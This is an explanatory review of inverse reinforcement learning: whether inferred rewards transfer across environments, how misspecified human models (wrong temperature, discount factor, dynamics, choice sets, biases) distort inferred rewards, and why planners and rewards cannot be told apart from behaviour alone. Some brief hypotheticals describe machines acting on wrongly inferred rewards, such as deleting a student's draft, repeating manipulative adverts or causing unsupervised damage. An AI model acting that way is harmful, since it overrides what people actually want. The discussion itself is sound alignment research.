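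Choosing the environments helped most when they varied unevenly. The method did slightly better without its first phase, even though the guarantee depends on that phase. Villin and colleagues conclude that the phase is longer than necessary.

With demonstrations from only one environment, a recovered reward transferred worse than a policy cloned from the expert. In the evenly varied sets, a policy cloned from many environments did almost as well as a recovered reward, so much of the benefit there came from the variety of the demonstrations. In the unevenly varied sets, a policy cloned from many environments did about as badly as a reward recovered from only one, and a reward recovered from well-chosen environments did clearly better.

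In another experiment, the expert had to find one of three goals in a maze, and the learner could choose from 100 mazes. Active choice without the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking turns with 100. It often chose mazes where walls blocked the way to every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the squares they can reach are equally rewarding.

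Villin and colleagues simulated all the experts in these experiments with the behavioural model that their method assumes, including the right temperature. They also extend the theory to imperfect experts, for example when the assumed temperature is wrong. The guarantees then include an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best behaviour under the assumed model. This error is small for small lapses, but larger for a commuter who stays at Home all week because of a false rumour.

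### Rewards that depend only on the state

When a second environment isn't available, an assumption about the reward can take its place. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward depends only on the agent's current state. This rules out reward B, which depends on the button, and leaves reward A, which still gives the right plan after the swap.

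Their method, AIRL, works like GAIL but gives the discriminator a particular form:

discriminator = exp(f) / (exp(f) + probability of the learner's action)

f = g(state) + γ × h(next state) − h(state)

The function g is the recovered reward, and h is meant to absorb any potential shaping. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the outcome of each action is certain, and the dynamics meet a condition called decomposability. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, which may be one of the two. The condition holds if chains of these links connect all the states. The commuter's world meets it because someone at Home can be at either place on the next step.

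*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a world where the agent must alternate between two states does not meet the condition. The agent never has a choice, so its behaviour reveals nothing about which state it prefers. The primer could not determine whether standard test environments, such as Atari games and simulated robots, meet the condition.

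Fu and colleagues tested transfer in two simulated tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and after training they moved the opening in the wall to the other side. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. The other methods had learned to follow the old path, which was now blocked. In the second task, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then disabled and shrank two of its legs. With AIRL's state-only reward, the ant learned to crawl forward on its hind legs and scored 130. A policy copied by GAIL scored −59 and didn't move forward at all. AIRL's reward therefore transferred much better than the copied policy, but still fell far short of the 316 scored by training on the true reward.

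Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can also make results worse. If the commuter had reward B, AIRL would still return reward A, because both rewards produce the same behaviour before the swap. On a standard running task with no change of environment, the state-only version of AIRL scored 892, and a version whose reward could also depend on the action scored 1,840.

Several later studies found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame unstable training more than the framework. They propose learning the reward with a stable algorithm that uses only fresh experience, then training the new policy with a more efficient one that reuses old experience. They also replace decomposability with a condition on the rank of the transition probabilities, and argue that large worlds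 with random dynamics almost always meet it. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes cases that meet Fu and colleagues' condition but fail a similar rank condition.

But the rank condition seems too weak to guarantee transfer. The world where the agent must alternate between two states meets the condition, even though every reward fits the behaviour there. Random dynamics also poorly represent places like road networks, where each junction leads to only a few others.

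### A test with real people

Nearly all this evidence comes from simulated experts, whose rewards the researchers wrote and kept the same in every environment. Real people may want different things when their environment changes. For example, someone who has to take a bus when the railway closes may discover that they like the bus.

We can partly check this by watching people in several environments. The commuter's behaviour before and after the swap gives four independent numbers, two for each period, but a reward has only three once we ignore the added constant. So if the commuter's wants had changed between the periods, usually no single reward would fit both.

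A more direct test would use a real change, such as a road closure or a new toll. Researchers could infer a reward from trips made before the change, use it to predict the routes people take afterwards, and compare the predictions with those of a policy cloned from the same trips. Tran and colleagues found little evidence of this kind in their review of travel research. Ideally, researchers would run the comparison twice, first with earlier trips made under a single set of road conditions and then with earlier trips that include other closures. If the reward predicts better than the clone both times, there is a strong case for recovering rewards. If the two do equally well when the data include other closures, it would be simpler to collect more varied data and copy the behaviour.

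## How wrong can the model of human behaviour be?

Real people may also depart from the behavioural model itself, a mismatch researchers call misspecification. Skalse and Abate think that no model of people will ever be exact, except perhaps in very narrow domains. If a small mismatch causes only a small error in the inferred reward, better models of people will steadily make that reward more accurate. But inferring what people want from their behaviour is much less promising if a small mismatch can ruin the result.

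### Actions, information and long-term plans

In an essay for the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Steinhardt and Evans describe three things an observer can easily get wrong about a person.

The model can be wrong about what the person did or could have done. If the observer thinks that an action was available when it wasn't, the person will seem to have avoided it on purpose. Even recognising an action can require assumptions. Suppose a video shows someone attacking a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values depends on mental processes that the video doesn't show, but a program that labels actions has to either count it as evidence or not.

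The model can also be wrong about what the person knew. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed may conclude that they wanted a walk. Similarly, if someone keeps resetting a password because they forget it, an observer who assumes they remember it may conclude that they enjoy resetting it.

The model can also be wrong about a person's long-term plans. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions correctly. An observer who understands the goal could predict all of them, but a few small mistakes about the plan would bring the score below 99%. The model that predicts best would then be wrong about what the person wants. The available data make this worse, since companies mostly have short records of many people. Their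 longer records cover only what people do online, so they may include a student reading course notes but omit the exam the student later passes.

One could object that people study differently for an exam than for fun, so the right model should predict the details better. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable but point to a case where a similar expectation failed. According to linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, yet models built on such trees predicted the next word worse than simpler models without them.

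They also simulated observers watching Alice put off a tedious task until the last of the nine days she has to do it. An observer who assumes that she is optimal apart from random noise becomes very confident after six days that she doesn't care about the task. When she does it, the estimate returns to roughly where it started, because this observer can only explain the whole sequence as noise. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting, the model of temptation from the section on beliefs and planning, never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

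### What the standard models tolerate

These examples show that errors can matter, but not which ones do. Skalse and Abate work this out for the three standard models. Let f be the model that the observer assumes and g the way the demonstrator really acts, so that each turns a reward into a policy. If the true reward is R, the observer sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward R′ that explains it under f. The assumed model tolerates the error if, for all rewards,

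f(R′) = g(R) implies that R′ is equivalent to R

They also require that f can explain any behaviour that g produces, and that f would give an equivalent reward if it were correct. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors tolerated if the best policies must be right | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must be right |
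|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any that leave the best actions the most likely | Only a wrong temperature |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they are hard to describe simply | Only a wrong entropy weight |

An observer who assumes optimal behaviour takes the demonstrator's actions to be exactly the best ones, so there is no room for error. The Boltzmann-rational model is more forgiving. It gives the right best policies if the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and, in every state s,

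the most likely actions = the actions with the highest Q(s, a)

For example, suppose the commuter has reward C, which is reward A with an extra loss of 2 for each trip home from Work. In both places, the commuter takes the worse action 10% of the time, however much reward that loses. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational commuter at temperature 1 infers that, in both places, the better action is worth log 9 (about 2.2) more than the worse one. That fits reward A multiplied by about 2.4. The observer identifies the best plan but wrongly concludes that travelling back and forth on every step is better than never leaving Home.

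If the commuter is Boltzmann-rational but has a temperature of 0.5, the observer infers exactly twice the true reward, and the ranking stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that no other kind of error is guaranteed to preserve the ranking. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), a summary for general readers, describes the optimality model as highly sensitive to errors, the Boltzmann-rational model as robust to at least moderate ones, and maximum causal entropy as somewhere in between.

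### A slightly wrong discount factor

None of the three models is robust to even a slightly wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate find this somewhat surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily.

Suppose a season ticket costs the commuter 89 now and saves them 100 on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, buying it is worth 90 − 89 = 1, so at temperature 1 the commuter buys it 73% of the time. An observer who knows about the saving but assumes a discount factor of 0.95 infers that the ticket costs 94, because 95 − 94 is also 1. Someone who then plans with this inferred cost and the correct discount factor values buying the ticket at 90 − 94 = −4 and advises against it.

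A smaller error can do the same harm when the stakes are higher. If the ticket costs 8,999 and saves 10,000, assuming 0.901 instead of 0.9 is enough. The observer infers a cost of 9,009, which makes the ticket worth −9. In general, what someone does depends on the difference between costs and benefits, which can be tiny compared with either.

The same is true of the dynamics. Suppose the commuter likes being at Work but stays at Home because, as in the previous section, one train in a thousand turns back and they would hate that. An observer who thinks trains always arrive will infer that the commuter dislikes Work or the journey. If the railway later becomes perfectly reliable, a machine given this inferred reward will leave the commuter at Home even though they would now rather go.

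Skalse and Abate prove that if the model has any error in the discount factor or dynamics, however small, the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. This distance ranges from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1.

Assuming something about the true reward alone doesn't help, but also limiting the rewards that the observer considers can. Suppose the commuter's true reward and all the observer's hypotheses depend only on the place. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9 then infers that Work is better than Home by 1.125 instead of 1. This has the same effect as a wrong temperature, so the ranking survives. Skalse and Abate show that, for a Boltzmann-rational observer, the exact ranking survives a wrong model of the dynamics only when the error has the same effect as a wrong temperature. The true reward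 must also be of the assumed kind.

### Nearly the same behaviour

We might hope that a model which always predicts behaviour almost correctly will also give an almost correct reward. Skalse and Abate prove that this holds exactly when very different rewards always lead to noticeably different policies:

distance(R₁, R₂) > ε implies distance(f(R₁), f(R₂)) > δ

Here δ is the largest error in the predicted policy, and ε is the largest error we are willing to accept in the reward. They then prove that no behavioural model meets this condition, for any δ above 0 and any ε below 1, if small changes in the reward lead to small changes in the behaviour it predicts. This result covers both noisy models.

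For example, if we divide reward A by 1,000, the commuter takes the better action 50.02% of the time at temperature 1. With the mirror image of this reward, they take that same action 49.98% of the time. The two rewards are as far apart as possible on the STARC scale, but a tiny error in the behavioural model or a slightly unlucky sample is enough to make us mistake one for the other.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof uses only rewards very close to zero, which are unlikely in practice. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't solve the problem. Potential shaping can add large numbers to both rewards without changing what the commuter does, so the commuter remains almost indifferent. We would have to require strong preferences instead.

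Very strong preferences are a problem too, because people then act almost optimally and their behaviour reveals little about how the worse policies rank. The noisy models are most informative about people between these extremes, who care about the outcome but still make mistakes.

### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they begin with a negative result. They prove that when actions are continuous, for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a demonstrator who differs from the model by as little as we like but leads the observer to infer a very wrong reward.

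Their illustration resembles the case of a person who sets a slider between 0 and 1 and may prefer either end. Suppose we see them choose 0.9 and infer that they like high settings. But suppose people who like low settings are a billion times more likely than our model predicts to choose a setting in an interval a trillionth wide around 0.9. They still do so less than once in a thousand choices, so our model describes them almost perfectly. Yet a choice of exactly 0.9 is now overwhelming evidence that the person likes low settings.

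Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely, because the bias has to be at exactly the actions that the observer happens to record. They therefore look for an assumption that rules it out. Suppose θ stands for the unknown numbers in the reward. They assume that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of θ, under both the assumed model and the true one. Roughly, this means that as θ increases, an action that has become less popular can't become more popular again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. They then prove that

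expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the true and assumed policies

where c measures how strongly concave the function is. The divergence is 0 when two policies are the same, and the average is over the states that the person actually visits.

Suppose the only unknown, θ, is how much better Work is than Home. Its true value is 1, but we know only that it lies between 0 and 2. Our model predicts that a commuter with θ = 1 takes the better action 71% of the time, but the commuter actually takes it 75% of the time. The divergence is about 0.004 and c is about 0.1, so the error in θ is at most about 0.28. With plenty of data, we would infer that θ is 1.22, an error of 0.22.

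The theorem also covers wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics, since Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most proportional to either error. For the discount factor, the limit is

2 × number of actions × largest reward × error in the discount factor / ((1 − assumed factor) × (1 − true factor))

This limit can be too large to offer much reassurance. For the commuter, with rewards of at most 1, assuming 0.89 instead of 0.9 gives a limit of about 3.6, nearly a thousand times the divergence in the last example.

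The result doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's. Hong and colleagues assume that only one value of θ fits the data when the model is right, while the theorems about discount factors and dynamics depend on many rewards fitting it. The limit also grows with the largest possible reward, which is why the expensive season ticket was so sensitive.

Hong and colleagues tested their theory on three small grids with a goal of unknown value, a nearer stopping point worth 1, and lava. The agent moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this randomness, and others were short-sighted. For both, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the observer had to infer the landing pad's position. It held both for demonstrators who misjudged the engine's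 power and for those still learning to play.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a version of Lunar Lander. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers cloned a single policy from all the recordings, then tried a series of behavioural models ranging from near-optimal play to this cloned policy. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model got closer to the cloned policy, with no sudden large errors.

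This is encouraging evidence from real people, but the test was fairly easy. The observer had to infer only one number, and each model in the series mixed in more of the right answer than the one before. A psychologist who adds one bias to a model but leaves out three others can't be sure of getting closer to the truth.

### The options people had

An observer can mistake which actions were available to a person, either by including some that weren't or by leaving out some that were. A robot that learns from a person's choice assumes that the choice was approximately the best in a choice set, such as all the movements the person could have demonstrated. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, classify the ways the robot can be wrong about this set. They find that the effects differ by class, and that some kinds of error neither help nor harm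 on average. Skalse and Abate cite the same work as showing that others can be catastrophic.

Suppose a woman takes the bus five days in a row. Beforehand, we thought she was equally likely to prefer the bus or the train, and we know that people take the one they prefer 90% of the time when both are running. If the trains were on strike, she had no choice, and we should still think that both preferences are equally likely. But if we don't know about the strike, we become more than 99.99% certain that she prefers the bus. Now suppose that both were running but we thought only the bus was. Then we learn nothing from her choices, but we don't become falsely confident either.

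This suggests that assuming too few options is safer than assuming too many. *I Know What You Meant* proves in general that underestimating a person's choice set has a better worst case than overestimating it. But a cautious robot will learn less from the person's choices than it could have.

### When irrationality helps

Human biases can make a person's reward harder to infer, but Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that biases can also make it easier, provided the observer models them correctly.

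One study simulated eight departures from perfect rationality by changing parts of the Bellman equation. For example, an optimistic agent overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a short-sighted one ignores rewards after a certain number of steps. The study tested these agents in 20 randomly generated worlds with 64 possible rewards. With enough data, seven of the eight departures could, at the right strength, make the agent's behaviour more informative about its reward than a perfectly rational agent's. The exception was a bias that changed how the agent perceived gains and losses.

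In a driving simulation, for example, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four possible rewards, so the observer learned almost nothing about which reward the driver had. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake. The table shows how well the observer inferred the reward when it knew how far ahead the driver planned. The probabilities are geometric averages calculated from the reported scores, and guessing would give 25%.

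| Steps planned ahead | Probability given to the true reward | Similarity of a single best estimate to the true reward (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

When the observer instead treated biased agents as Boltzmann-rational, the results were often very poor, and sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial probabilities. In one grid, a short-sighted agent went to a nearby reward because it couldn't see as far as a larger one. The observer took this as evidence that the nearby reward was nearly as good.

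A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true of an observer who knew the agent was short-sighted but was wrong about how. These results support the practical case for better models more directly than Hong and colleagues' series of mixtures, because the observers' models were wrong in ways a psychologist's might be. However, all the demonstrators were simulated.

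### A correct model of temptation

Even with a perfect model of a bias, an observer may not learn enough about the agent's rewards. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask what an observer could learn if the behavioural model correctly allowed for hyperbolic discounting.

In their example, buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1. On the next step, the person can exercise, for a reward of −16 immediately and 30 one step later, or go home, for a reward of 0. The person discounts a reward t steps away by dividing it by 1 + t. At the start, buying a membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. Once they have the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

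The section on beliefs and planning described a naive person, who buys the gym membership and then goes home, and a sophisticated person, who never buys it. Skalse and Abate add a resolute person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises. They define a noisy version of each, like the Boltzmann-rational model. For each version, they prove that in almost any environment where the process ends after a limited number of steps, some of the rewards that fit the behaviour have different best policies from each other for an agent with a constant discount factor. The only exception is when that factor matches the person's discounting over the first step, which is 0.5 in the gym example.

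Suppose we know that someone is naive and has a temperature of 1. The original reward and a reward of 1 for buying the membership, −2 for exercising and 2 for the benefit both predict that they will buy a membership 73% of the time and then exercise 27% of the time. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, exercising is worth −16 + 27 = 11 under the original reward but −2 + 1.8 = −0.2 under the second. So even with an exact model of their weakness, we can't tell whether they would be grateful for encouragement to exercise or just like being a member.

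Skalse and Abate leave open what happens when the observer also has the wrong kind of discounting in mind.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Skalse and Abate conclude that people should use IRL with caution, while Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people are worth the effort. Both can be right. The theorems show that a nearly correct model comes with no guarantee, but not how often it fails. The experiments suggest that failures are uncommon in small tasks where the researchers know the right form of the reward and only a few numbers are unknown. They are weaker evidence about a person's values in general, where nobody knows the right form.

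More realistic tests are difficult because we usually don't know people's true rewards. When Kim and colleagues modelled foresight, their predictions improved but the inferred rewards changed little. The rewards may already have been about right, or both models may have shared some larger error. Hong and colleagues could measure the error in Lunar Lander only because they had placed the landing pad themselves and so knew the true reward. In similar experiments, researchers could give people more complicated goals and compare behavioural models they had chosen before seeing the data.

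How much the missing guarantees matter depends on what the reward is used for. A navigation app with a slightly wrong reward suggests some poor routes, which drivers can ignore. A powerful machine that pursues a wrong reward without supervision could do much more damage, possibly in a single failure. For such uses, Skalse and Abate recommend evaluating inferred rewards carefully, combining behaviour with other sources of data, and using planning methods that allow for a wrong reward. It would also make sense to infer the reward under several plausible models of the person. If these models lead to different actions, the machine could ask the person what to do.

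## Can values be told apart from biases by observation?

Any assumed model of people is likely to be somewhat wrong, so we might try to learn the model from data along with the reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who attributes this to random mistakes can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later. An observer who thinks the student overvalues the near future may conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and a machine acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy rewriting it.

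The machine could learn the student's planner instead of assuming a particular bias. The planner is whatever turns the student's reward into behaviour, including their skill, limits and biases. But the machine would then have to infer both the planner and the reward from the same behaviour.

### Any reward can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R), where p is the planner and R is the reward. A pair fits the person's policy π if

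p(R) = π

Even if the machine knows the environment and exactly what the person would do in every situation, every reward fits the person's behaviour. The proof is short. For any reward, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy.

The commuter always goes to Work and stays there. So far we have explained this behaviour with reward A and good planning, but the other pairs in the table fit it equally well.

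| Planner | Reward | What a machine would do to maximise this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | Reward A: 1 for each step that begins at Work | Get the commuter to Work and keep them there |
| Indifferent: goes to Work and stays there whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for going at Home and for staying at Work, 0 otherwise | Have the commuter do exactly what they do now |
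| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for going at Home and for staying at Work, 0 otherwise | Keep the commuter at Home |
| Plans as badly as possible | Reward A reversed: −1 for each step that begins at Work | Keep the commuter at Home |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. The greedy commuter is perfectly rational and wants only to do what they already do. The anti-greedy commuter hates everything they do but does it anyway because they always pick the worst option. The last row reverses both parts of the first row, and the two reversals cancel out.

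Watching the commuter in more environments doesn't help tell values from biases. Swapping the buttons at Home distinguished reward A from reward B because we assumed that the commuter plans well. A commuter who hates Work and plans as badly as possible would still press the button that leads to Work after the swap. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of ambiguity to Amin and Singh's two, one that no set of experiments is guaranteed to resolve.

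Advertising shows why it matters which explanation of behaviour a machine accepts. Suppose people see a manipulative advert and then buy the product. They may plan well and like the product, or the advert may have interfered with their planning and they would rather have kept the money. Both explanations fit the sales figures, but a machine that accepts the first will keep showing the advert.

### Half of the worst possible loss

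A machine that doesn't know the reward might at least look for a policy that limits the damage. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how little this can achieve. If the reward for each step can be anything between −1 and 1, then for any policy the machine follows,

its largest regret under any reward ≥ ½ × the largest regret of any policy under any reward

Suppose the commuter starts at Home and the discount factor is 0.9. The discounted total must lie between −10 and 10, so no policy can lose more than 20. Consider a reward of −1 for staying at Home and 1 for everything else, and the same reward with its signs flipped. The best policy is worth 10 under either reward. A policy worth v under the first is worth −v under the second, so it loses 10 − v under the first and 10 + v under the second. These losses add up to 20, so at least one is 10 or more.

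This describes the worst case. A machine with good reason to assign the first reward a much higher probability could do well on average. But to infer such probabilities from behaviour, it would first need assumptions about which planners are likely.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. It seems well suited to ruling out the explanation that a commuter hates everything they do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. In a typical prior based on this measure, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability.

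Their argument has three steps:

1. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns any pair that fits into the policy. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. A few short instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy pair's reward, for example, is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

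Suppose the shortest program for someone's policy has a million bits, and each of these conversions takes 100 more bits. Then every pair that fits the policy needs at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,100 bits. If the true pair needs 1,001,100 bits, the prior makes each degenerate pair at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as the true one.

We could exclude the degenerate pairs by hand, but the reversed pair would remain. It needs only two extra minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward. If these took ten bits, the reversed pair would be about a thousand times less probable, but that penalty depends on the programming language. In a language whose basic operation is to minimise, the reversed pair could be the shorter one.

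Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Counting the program's running time doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy. Choosing the simplest reward favours a reward of 0, and choosing the simplest planner favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it allows mixtures, such as a commuter who is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the others.

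### How strong is the argument?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible, but only conjecture that the true pair is more complicated. One of their reasons is that human biases are very detailed. In one anchoring experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner would have to include the strength of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

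They also argue that the true pair contains information that the policy lacks, because people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people change their minds about their own values when the order of the questions changes. Thinkers have also searched for thousands of years for a simple account of human rationality without finding one.

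These reasons are not conclusive. Human behaviour is very complicated, so the true pair could be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce it. If the brain combines wants with a planning process, the shortest program for the policy may do the same, and the degenerate pairs would have to include that program. A similar argument would count against relying on simplicity in physics, because a single law that lists everything that ever happens could explain the history of the universe. Yet most scientists still expect simplicity to help them find the real laws.

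Even if the shortest program has separate parts, none of them is labelled "reward". There might be dozens, and someone would still have to decide which ones a machine should serve and which it should correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result also depends on the choice of language and is false in some languages. For example, a language could represent the true pair as the single character 0 and make every other pair extremely long. They therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations such as reversing a reward need only short programs, though "reasonable" has no generally accepted definition. This assumption limits the theorem, but a special language would do little to help identify the true pair, because someone would already have to know the pair to design the language.

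A more important limit is that the result assumes the machine knows only the environment and the policy. Assuming perfect knowledge of the policy makes the result stronger, since it means more data on behaviour can't help. But the result doesn't cover evidence about how people arrive at their decisions.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her hand is so strong that she loses only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win because she is attracted to him, and have judged from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are opposites, and both explain the call. If we could see how Alice decided, we might find that she considered only the cards, which would suggest that she wants the money.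 But to see that, we would have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner.

### Normative assumptions

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. The theorem applies to people as well, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. These "normative assumptions" concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The philosopher David Hume similarly argued that one can't work out what ought to be from what is without assuming something more.

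Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would solve the problem. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) gives some examples: anchoring is a bias, people are at least weakly rational, and people often don't think of actions they have never seen before.

In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a machine learns roughly what a preference is from a few labelled examples like these. It can then learn the rest from psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels. Without the examples, the machine could treat this writing as just more behaviour. When someone says "I wish I could stop smoking", it might conclude that they like saying so, much as we might not take a dishonest politician's speech literally.

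In the pessimistic scenario, our preferences and biases are too entangled for a machine to learn to separate them from a few examples. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and notes that the moral preference for purity uses part of the emotion of disgust. The machine would sort the examples correctly but make large mistakes on other cases. Greater intelligence wouldn't help if the categories were unclear. We could test which scenario is closer to the truth by giving a machine labels for some biases and checking whether it classifies very different ones as people do.

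A reader of Armstrong's essay suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people tend to give less weight to the future when they act than when they say how one should act. If their wants and beliefs are the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. This comparison could reduce the number of labels a machine needs, but someone would still have to decide whether actions or approval come closer to what people really want, since people may approve of exercise because it sounds good and skip it because they dislike it.

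### Accurate prediction isn't enough

Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a related argument in 2015. Suppose we have unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and we want to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes every difficulty about data and computation, but he considers it wide open.

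Christiano argues that we lack a standard for judging the answer, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann offer an impossibility proof. Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person would only reproduce what the person does. To do better than the person, a machine must know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. "The error model isn't an afterthought", as Christiano puts it, and describing how people fall short of rationality is probably no easier than describing all of their behaviour.

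Cognitive science may not give us a usable account of what the brain is trying to achieve. Christiano suspects that the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what we want a machine to pursue for us. The question may also have no well-defined answer.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks in which people are nearly rational and a simple model of their errors is good enough. Driving from one place to another is one of these tasks, but designing a city or running a company probably isn't. Inverse reinforcement learning has so far worked best for things like route recommendation, which fits this exception.

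### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases by adding assumptions that are weaker than a complete model of the person. First, they assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough by itself, because a demonstrator who always minimises the reversed reward also plans consistently. They therefore add one of two further assumptions:

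- *Some rewards are known*: The observer learns the planner from tasks where it knows what the demonstrator wants, then uses it to infer the rewards in other tasks.
- *The demonstrator is close to optimal*: The observer begins with a planner trained to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator.

The planner is a neural network that uses an approximate form of the Bellman equations to compute a policy from a map and a reward. The observer can adjust either the network or the rewards until the policy matches what the demonstrator did.

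Shah and colleagues tested both methods on randomly generated 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that had a positive or negative reward. They simulated an optimal demonstrator and five biased ones, plus a noisy version of each. Two of the biased ones discounted hyperbolically, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about the results of its actions, and one was underconfident about them. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations, and the method that relied on known rewards had the rewards for 7,000 of them.

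The table shows the reward a machine earned when it planned with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The two group averages come from the reported scores of the individual demonstrators.

| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour | 75% | 85% | 80% |
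| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned planner, demonstrator close to optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes nearly optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But for demonstrators without noise, it worked no better than assuming optimal behaviour with the same kind of network, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals that square's location, which is nearly all the information needed for this task.

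The clearest success was with the two noisy demonstrators who discounted hyperbolically, for whom the learned planner averaged 99% when some rewards were known. Assuming Boltzmann-rational behaviour gave 76%, as did learning the planner on the assumption that the demonstrator was close to optimal. Knowing what someone wants in some situations can therefore help a great deal in discovering their biases.

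The neural network was also an imperfect planner. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner earned 98% of the maximum, while the two learned planners earned 87% and 86%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases, and recommend combining data with what we already know about human biases. Their conclusion holds for demonstrators without noise, but with noisy ones the exact planner usually did much worse than the learned planners because it assumed almost no noise. A better network might also reduce the loss from imperfect planning.

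They also tried learning the planner and the rewards together without starting from an optimal planner. The inferred rewards were almost worthless, earning only 3% of the maximum. Yet with an optimal demonstrator, this version correctly predicted 72% of the demonstrator's actions in new grids, more than any other method. The exact planner predicted only 26%, partly because several actions are often equally good. This illustrates Christiano's point that we may learn little about what someone wants from the model that best predicts their actions.

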